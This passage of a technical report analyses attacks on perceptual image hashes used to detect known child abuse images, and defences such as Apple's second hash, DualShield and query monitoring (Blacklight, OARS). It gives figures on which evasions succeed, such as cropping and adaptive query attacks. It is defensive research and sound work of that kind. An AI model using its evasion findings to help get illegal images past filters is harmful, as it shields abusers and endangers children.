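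The definition of success matters just as much. Madden and colleagues counted a forced match only if the altered image's hash differed from the target's in fewer than 10% of its bits. This is realistic for PDQ, whose usual limit of 30 bits is about 12% of the hash. The earlier forced matches in their comparison only had to come within 30%, which for PDQ means up to 77 bits, and a platform using the usual limit would not treat a difference that large as a match.

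For evasion, however, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the bits. A copy escapes PDQ's usual limit once 31 bits differ, so some of the attempts they scored as failures would have worked against a real platform. Even by this strict standard, PDQ resisted almost every attempt but PhotoDNA did much worse, so the results were less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. Their evidence that forcing a match is hard is therefore stronger than their evidence that evasion is hard.

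Madden and colleagues also propose flipping a random tenth of the bits in each hash, so that an attacker's trials give unreliable feedback. This made evasion much rarer in their tests. But a tenth of PDQ's bits is about 26, so even an untouched copy would differ from its listed hash by about 26 bits, leaving only about four more before it exceeded the matching limit. A platform using this defence would have to raise that limit and accept more false matches.

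### On the server or on the device

If matching runs on a server, the company can keep both the hashing program and the list secret. Someone who wants to know whether an altered illegal image still matches has to upload it, and a match may lead to a police report. The same secrecy would help a perturbation detector on that server, but it might help only modestly, because Carlini and Wagner found that images built to fool one copy of a detector usually fooled another.

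An attacker can extract and inspect a filter that runs on a phone, and Twenning and colleagues expect more attacks to succeed there for this reason. McKeown and Buchanan, for example, tested a copy of NeuralHash taken from the iPhone's firmware. Attackers could presumably extract a detector installed beside the hash in the same way. An attacker with limited knowledge of the detector would then have perfect knowledge of it and could run unlimited trials in private. Under those conditions, Bryniarski and colleagues evaded four detectors on every attempt at their larger perturbation limit.

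Levy and Robinson add that an offender can run a modified app that leaves out the check. They consider this a real problem when offenders exchange images with one another, but a much smaller one when an offender is trying to groom a child, because the child has no reason to tamper with their own phone.

Some methods hide the hashing program from the phone's owner. In one that Levy and Robinson describe, the program stays off the phone, and the phone sends the image in encrypted form to several servers, which compute the hash together without any of them seeing the image. The extra communication takes time, and in 2022 Levy and Robinson judged similar methods too resource-intensive for running machine-learning classifiers, which include most perturbation detectors.

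Companies consider on-device filters mainly because end-to-end encryption prevents their servers from seeing messages. An interim EU regulation lets messaging providers scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes an amendment excluding communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to cover checks on the phone just before a message is encrypted. As of late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about whether scans of unencrypted messages must be targeted and approved by a judge, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

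### Apple's second hash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that split the work between the phone and the server. Apple designed it to work like this:

1. The phone computes the NeuralHash of each photograph on its way to iCloud Photos and compares it with an encrypted list. Apple includes a hash on the list only if child safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions have supplied it.
2. The phone uploads an encrypted voucher with the photograph. The voucher contains the result of the comparison, which the phone itself cannot read, and a reduced version of the picture, such as a low-resolution copy.
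3. Apple's servers can open an account's matching vouchers only when the number of matches passes a threshold, initially 30.
4. The servers compute a second, independent perceptual hash from the reduced pictures and compare it with hashes of the known images.
5. If the second hash confirms the matches, Apple's reviewers look at the reduced pictures. If these show child sexual abuse, the reviewers disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

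The threshold in step 3 guards against flagging an account by accident. Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion, and assumed that NeuralHash would falsely match one photograph in a million. Apple calls this assumption two orders of magnitude more cautious than its measured rate of three in 100 million, but the difference is a factor of about 33. If false matches occur independently, an account would need more than five million photographs before its chance of collecting 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

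An attacker can invalidate this calculation because forged matches are not independent accidents. Someone who can make one harmless picture match can make 30 and try to get them into another person's library. Apple added the second hash for this case. Altering a picture to match NeuralHash does not in itself make it match a different hash, so the server should reject the picture before any reviewer sees it.

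The table shows how the second hash would fare in this and three other situations.

| Situation | Would the second hash help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pictures altered to match NeuralHash | Yes | Human reviewers |
| An illegal image altered so that NeuralHash misses it | No, because it never reaches the second hash | Nothing in this design |
| Real illegal images planted in someone's account | No, because both hashes match correctly | A police investigation |
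| A harmless image wrongly placed on the list | Probably not, because both lists may contain it | The two-jurisdiction rule and human reviewers |

Requiring two matches can only reduce the number of images that reach a reviewer, so if the second hash affects evasion at all, it makes it slightly easier. Apple seems to have accepted this. The technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that people could avoid the scan by turning off photo sharing to iCloud, and concludes that the design assumed no one would make a real attempt to evade it.

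The blog also argues that the second hash must be secret as well as independent, since an attacker who knew both hashes might create a picture that matched both. Warren He and colleagues had shown the same weakness in combined detectors. Running the second hash only on servers makes it harder to study, and Apple could replace it if it leaked. McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier work in which attacks transferred poorly between neural-network and conventional hashes. Since NeuralHash uses a neural network, a conventional hash would probably have been the better partner.

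Apple later withdrew the proposal, so the second hash never faced real attackers.

### What a perturbation detector could add

A platform could use a detector to check images that have already matched. There would be few of these, so the detector could be slow, and a flag would warn the reviewer that the match might be a forgery. A second perceptual hash looks better for this purpose, because it needs no examples of attacks and is designed to tolerate ordinary edits, which can set off a detector.

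A flag should also never cancel a match by itself. An illegal image is still illegal after someone perturbs it, and if the system discarded every flagged match, offenders could avoid being reported by perturbing images to trigger the filter. The same caution applies less strongly to a second hash, because it compares the picture with the known images.

Unlike Apple's second hash, a detector can examine images that matched nothing, so it could flag images altered to evade matching. But the flag wouldn't show which listed image the picture came from, if any. A purifier might restore the match, as FaceGuard's often did for faces, but nobody seems to have tested one on perceptual hashes.

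A simpler option would be to search again with a looser limit, but only for flagged images. Suppose a detector flags 0.3% of harmless uploads, about FaceGuard's rate on faces, and the looser search wrongly matches one picture in 1,000. Out of a million harmless uploads, the detector would flag 3,000 and the second search would send about three of those to reviewers, compared with about 1,000 if the looser search ran on every upload. The detector would make a looser limit practical, even though its false alarms would far outnumber the attacks.

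This depends on the detector catching the right images, which is uncertain. Most of the detectors described earlier learned from perturbations aimed at neural networks, often limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255 or less. PhotoDNA and PDQ are not neural networks, so perturbations aimed at them may look quite different, and several of those detectors did badly on unfamiliar attacks. But the perturbations may also be larger, and Deb and colleagues found large perturbations easier to detect. Madden and colleagues allowed an average distortion of 0.1, or about 25 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

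An attacker who knew about the detector could try to make a single image that both passes the detector and avoids a hash match. If the detector ran on a server and the platform didn't reveal which uploads it had searched twice, the attacker would have to do this without seeing the detector's output.

### Ordinary edits

FaceGuard's false positive rate of 0.3% may be optimistic for a social network, because it was measured on a standard collection of photographs. People add filters, captions and stickers to the pictures they upload, and they save and resend copies that other services have already compressed. All of this changes pixel values, and some of it leaves the kinds of traces that detectors look for.

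The Perturbation Forgery detector found adversarial stickers on faces almost perfectly, apparently because digital editing leaves obvious traces. A harmless cartoon hat pasted on a photograph leaves such traces too, so a detector that relies on them would flag a large share of memes.

Recompression also leaves marks, which a detector trained on untouched photographs may mistake for tampering. Designers could reduce these errors by including ordinary edits among the natural images in the training data, as Goonatilake and Ateniese did. Designers should also report false positive rates on edited pictures separately. To test hashes, McKeown and Buchanan made everyday variants of 250,000 photographs, including compressed and watermarked copies and the small thumbnails that Windows generates. A detector's designer could use a similarly large collection of such variants to count false alarms.

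Known illegal images can also be altered without any attempt to evade detection. Levy and Robinson describe people with no sexual interest in children who share such images out of disgust or as a misguided joke, and think this accounts for many of the reports that NCMEC receives. Copies shared this way may have been captioned and compressed, so a perturbation flag on one of them would be no evidence of the uploader's intentions.

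### Human review

Levy and Robinson describe three checks that normally follow an automated match: a moderator at the company looks at the image, NCMEC examines the company's report, and the national law enforcement agency decides what to do. A few companies skip the first check. In 2021 the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 of them to local police forces. Some of the others were incomplete or turned out not to involve child abuse.

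Human review is a strong defence against forged matches, because the attacker has to fool a person as well as match a hash. Apple's reviewers would have decided whether a reduced copy of the photograph showed child sexual abuse, and they would not have needed to know which listed image it had matched. They would therefore have rejected a forged match that looked like a landscape.

However, Levy and Robinson warn that an attacker could overwhelm reviewers by sending matching content in bulk. An automatic check before review would save reviewers' time for real cases, even if they would eventually have caught every forgery. A second hash could serve as this check, and a detector could help by moving suspected forgeries to the back of the queue without deleting them.

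Twenning and colleagues point out that human review doesn't catch missed matches, because moderators never see images that were not matched. A platform could send moderators every image the detector flags, whether or not it matched, but they would then see many private photographs unrelated to anything on the list. Searching the flagged images again with a looser matching threshold would expose far fewer.

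## Defences that do not look for a perturbation

Designers can protect a matcher without checking individual images for alterations. DualShield, published in August 2026, makes the match harder to break. Query monitoring, also called stateful detection, detects the long series of trial images that an attacker submits while searching for one that works.

### How DualShield strengthens a match

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, a defence for perceptual hashes computed by a neural network, such as NeuralHash. DualShield leaves the network unchanged and adds one step before publication and another at matching time.

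The step before publication is called hardening. The publisher changes the image slightly so that copies of it will be harder to push out of matching range. The method is projected gradient descent, used this time for the defender:

1. Compare the image with altered copies of itself and with unrelated images, adding random noise each time.
2. Adjust the pixels so that the copies match by a wider margin and the unrelated images still don't match.
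3. Move back any pixel value that has changed by more than 16 brightness levels, and repeat for 200 rounds.

The publisher releases only the hardened image and stores it as the reference. Anyone who tries to alter the downloaded image starts further from the match threshold.

The step at matching time is called smoothing. The system adds random noise to both the reference and the submitted image, then compares their hashes. It does this 100 times, with fresh noise each time, and uses the majority result. A perturbation that only just crosses the threshold in one comparison may fail in most of the others.

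### What the certificate guarantees

Smoothing comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), and it allows a mathematical guarantee called a certificate. Let p be the probability that a noisy comparison gives a match, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If p is above ½, no perturbation of the submitted image with an L2 size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority decision. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. DualShield uses σ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If 84% of noisy comparisons match, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1 and R is 0.1. If 97.7% match, R is 0.2.

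The noise turns the submitted image into a cloud of nearby images, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case for the defender, all the non-matching images lie beyond a flat boundary, and the perturbation shifts the cloud straight towards it. When p is 84%, that boundary is one σ from the centre of the cloud, so the attacker has to shift the cloud by σ to move half of it across. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds against every attacker, including one with perfect knowledge and an entirely new method.

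Nobody can measure p exactly, so DualShield runs another 5,000 noisy comparisons and uses a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. The average certified radius was 0.2993 for seven of the eight hashes that Sun and colleagues tested, and 0.2987 for NeuralHash. These figures are so similar because 0.2993 is the largest radius the procedure can certify. Even if all 5,000 comparisons match, the lower limit for p is 0.9986, which makes R 0.2993. The hashes may differ a lot in how large a change they could withstand beyond that radius.

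The guarantee also covers only very small changes. The test images had 512 × 512 pixels, or 786,432 colour values. Within a radius of 0.2993, an attacker can change about 5,800 of those values, less than 1%, by one brightness level each. The guarantee does not cover cropping or rotating the image.

A useless hash can also get a perfect certificate if it matches every image, because no change to an image would then evade it. One of the eight, C-PDQ, got the top radius even though it matched every pair of unrelated images at the threshold used in the tests.

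### DualShield against attackers

Sun and colleagues used 300 pairs of images for each hash, drawn from ImageNet and MS-COCO photographs and pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. They gave a perfect-knowledge attacker L2 budgets of 40, 90 and 180. Spread evenly over an image, these budgets change each pixel value by about 12, 26 and 52 brightness levels, all above the 8 levels common in tests of detectors.

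Across all hashes and budgets, the attack succeeded on average 98.6% of the time against the original hashes, 43.8% with smoothing alone and 11.8% with smoothing and hardening. The table shows how often copies escaped matching. The last two columns are for a crop that keeps 90% of the width and height.

| Hash | DualShield, budget 40 | DualShield, budget 90 | DualShield, budget 180 | Crop, original hash | Crop, DualShield |
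|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0% | 1.7% | 60.0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| DINOHash | 0% | 2.7% | 39.3% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| HybridHash | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| SSCD | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 79.3% |
| SimDINO | 0.7% | 32.0% | 98.3% | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| ViT2Hash | 0% | 0.3% | 35.7% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| C-PDNA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| C-PDQ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results at budget 40 are impressive, and an attacker who uses a budget of 180 ruins the picture. But cropping is a serious problem for some hashes. Trimming the edges gets a picture past SSCD with DualShield four times out of five, and rotating it by 2° works 69% of the time, so evading it doesn't require an adversarial attack. HybridHash does best, because it resists both the attack and cropping and still tells most unrelated images apart.

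The perfect-knowledge attack may also have been weaker than it could be. Sun and colleagues don't mention averaging its gradients over the random noise, and a similar approach defeated the dropout detector. An attacker without access to the hash's gradients succeeded 20.6% of the time against the original hashes and 1.3% of the time against DualShield, but could make only 1,500 queries per image.

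To check for false matches, Sun and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated images for each hash. With DualShield, five hashes produced no false matches, HybridHash matched 0.3% of pairs and C-PDNA matched 5.65%. Finding none in 2,000 pairs shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.15%, and a platform that compares each upload with a million references needs a rate thousands of times lower. The study doesn't test attackers who try to force a false match. However, the certificate would also protect a "no match" decision against very small changes.

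### When the defender cannot alter the reference

Hardening works only if the defender controls the image before anyone else has it. A news agency could harden its own photographs, but a child safety organisation would have to rely on smoothing for illegal images that are already circulating. At budget 40, smoothing alone let through 43.7% of attacks on NeuralHash, 56.0% on SSCD and 64.7% on SimDINO. An attacker who obtains an unhardened original would presumably recover much of the advantage that hardening removes.

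Smoothing adds noise to the reference image, so the system must have the image itself, but platforms that screen uploads usually receive only hashes. The organisation that keeps the list could perhaps supply the hashes of 100 noisy versions of each image instead.

Hardening also changes how a picture looks. Hardened pictures had an average SSIM (a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images) of 0.99 for C-PDQ, but 0.70 for DINOHash and 0.63 for ViT2Hash. Images from the budget-40 attack on the original hashes scored about 0.62, so by this measure some hardened pictures differ from their originals about as much as attacked ones do. Photographers might well object to these changes. A perturbation detector might also flag hardened pictures and every innocent copy of them, which would make the two defences awkward to combine.

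### Watching for trial images

An attacker who has a copy of the matcher can compute gradients in private. One who can only submit images has to estimate them. A common method, NES, submits n noisy copies of the current image x and combines the answers:

gradient ≈ (1/(nσ)) Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the random noise in copy i and L is the loss. Noise that raises the loss gets more weight, so the average points roughly uphill. Each step needs a new batch of copies, and a whole attack usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, many of them almost identical.

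*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this pattern in a history kept for each account. The system converts every submitted image to an embedding and measures its average distance from the most similar earlier images in that history. If the distance is too small, the system closes the account.

This assumes that accounts are hard to get. Such defences also assume that account holders hardly work together, according to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023). In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) completed one type of attack on this system with an average of two accounts, and the slowest took 21.

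Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, dropped the assumption. Blacklight keeps one history for all accounts and rejects suspicious queries without closing anything. It works like this:

1. Round each pixel value to a coarse scale with steps of 50, which removes most small changes.
2. Write the values out in a row and take every run of 20 consecutive values. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,053 such runs.
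3. Convert each run to a number with a one-way hash and a secret key, and keep the 50 highest numbers as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any earlier one.

Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes only about 0.33 numbers in the fingerprint. An attacker without the secret key can't tell which runs the fingerprint includes.

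Blacklight detected every attack in its main tests, usually within two to seven queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of natural images set it off. Other tests used adaptive attackers, including one that paused after each rejection until the system cleared its history. With the history assumed to clear once a day, the fastest attack using this method would have taken about three years.

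### An attack that learns from rejections

An attacker learns from every rejection that two images were too similar. Feng and colleagues use this information in an attack called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which can be added to most existing query attacks. OARS first submits noisy copies of an image to find the smallest amount of noise that avoids rejection. It then uses that amount to estimate gradients and choose its steps, and draws new noise whenever the system rejects a query.

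Feng and colleagues' tests of OARS included a network that identifies 307 people from their faces. Blacklight had stopped all six standard attacks on this network. With OARS, the NES attack succeeded every time, after an average of 7,719 queries, and the SurFree attack succeeded 98% of the time, after an average of 167. The SurFree attack would cost at most about 25 cents at the $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries that commercial services typically charged.

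Stricter settings helped little. When Feng and colleagues lowered the similarity at which Blacklight rejects an image, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they replaced its fingerprints with PDQ hashes, NES still succeeded 96% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on how many attacks such systems can detect at a given false positive rate.

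### Looking at the whole series

Later systems examine a series of queries together. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new image to the most similar earlier ones. The links from an attack form a tree, with a cluster of trial images around each step, while those from ordinary queries form no regular shape. The OARS attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this system and 77.63% against Blacklight.

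*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) also uses the classifier's answers. The first of its two phases groups similar images much as Blacklight does, but rounds more coarsely, in steps of 80, and with some randomness. Once a group contains 15 images, the second phase uses the soft labels, which are the probabilities that the classifier assigned. It tracks the probability of the first image's label through the series. In an attack, each image depends on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, checks whether earlier values help to predict later ones.

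This solves a problem with Blacklight, which can't distinguish an attack from a series of security camera frames. Lee and colleagues tested both systems on 100 attack series and 300 harmless ones, including camera frames and noisy copies of one picture. On small images, Blacklight flagged every attack but also 197 of the harmless series. The new system flagged every attack and none of the harmless ones, on small and large images.

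In a harder test, with attacks hidden among thousands of other queries, it found all the attack queries on average, with a false positive rate of 0% for small images and 6% for large ones. Lee and colleagues define that rate here as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it isn't comparable with Blacklight's false positive rate of 0.1% of natural images.

### Does OARS now need conspicuous noise?

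Lee and colleagues ran two OARS attacks against the first phase of their system, on 20 small and 20 large images. Neither attack succeeded on any image within 50,000 queries. OARS settled on noise about twice as strong as it used against Blacklight. Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker can get through only by adding so much noise that the result defeats the purpose of an adversarial example.

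The evidence for this is thin. None of the 20 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The attacks may also have been badly tuned, because the same two never succeeded against Blacklight on small images, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for them. Lee and colleagues didn't try OARS with NES or SurFree, the attacks that had worked best on faces.

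The argument also confuses making the attack harder with making a successful image look noisy. OARS adds the noise to trial images, which no person needs to look at, and the final image doesn't have to contain it. Stronger noise does make the gradient estimates cruder, so the attack becomes slower and may fail.

A system that needs 15 similar images to detect an attack will also miss one that takes only a few queries. In Feng's tests, an attack that tries random coloured squares, combined with small random rotations and shifts, beat Blacklight on 33% of small images after an average of two queries.

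### Attackers who never query

Query monitoring does not work against an attacker who doesn't need to submit trial images. Steven Chen and colleagues acknowledged this for attacks built on a substitute model, and suggested adding a separate defence against them. The weakness is more serious for image matching, because an attacker can test altered pictures against PDQ or NeuralHash on their own computer and upload only the final version.

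Monitoring makes more sense for a face matcher or an image search engine that runs on a company's server and returns scores. But many harmless queries to these systems resemble one another, because the same person logs in every day and thousands of people search for the same viral picture. The 2026 system might handle such queries, since it handled camera frames, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on classifiers. To use it for matching, a designer would have to replace the soft labels with similarity scores.

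### Costs compared with a detector

| | Perturbation detector | DualShield | Query monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in accuracy | Flags some natural images | Misses more cropped and rotated copies with some hashes | May reject harmless series of similar images |
| Computation | Often one small network per image | 100 noisy comparisons per pair, plus 5,000 for a certificate | About 5 milliseconds per query in the 2026 system |
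| Data kept | None about users | Reference images, or many hashes of each | A record of everyone's recent queries |

DualShield's most serious drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each comparison hashes two noisy images, and certifying one pair takes more than 10,000 hash computations. A platform could first run an ordinary search with a loose threshold and apply smoothing only to the candidates, but an image that evaded the first search would then never reach the smoothing step.

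Monitoring takes few resources but raises a privacy problem that a detector doesn't, because it has to store what people submitted. Storing whole pictures would be the worst option, which is partly why Chen and colleagues kept embeddings instead. Blacklight keeps only one-way hashes, and fingerprints for a million queries take about 2 gigabytes. Clearing the history often protects users and saves space, but as *AdvQDet* (2024) points out, the less a defender stores, the shorter the period over which it can recognise an attack. In an end-to-end encrypted service, the history would have to stay on the user's phone, where an attacker could delete it.
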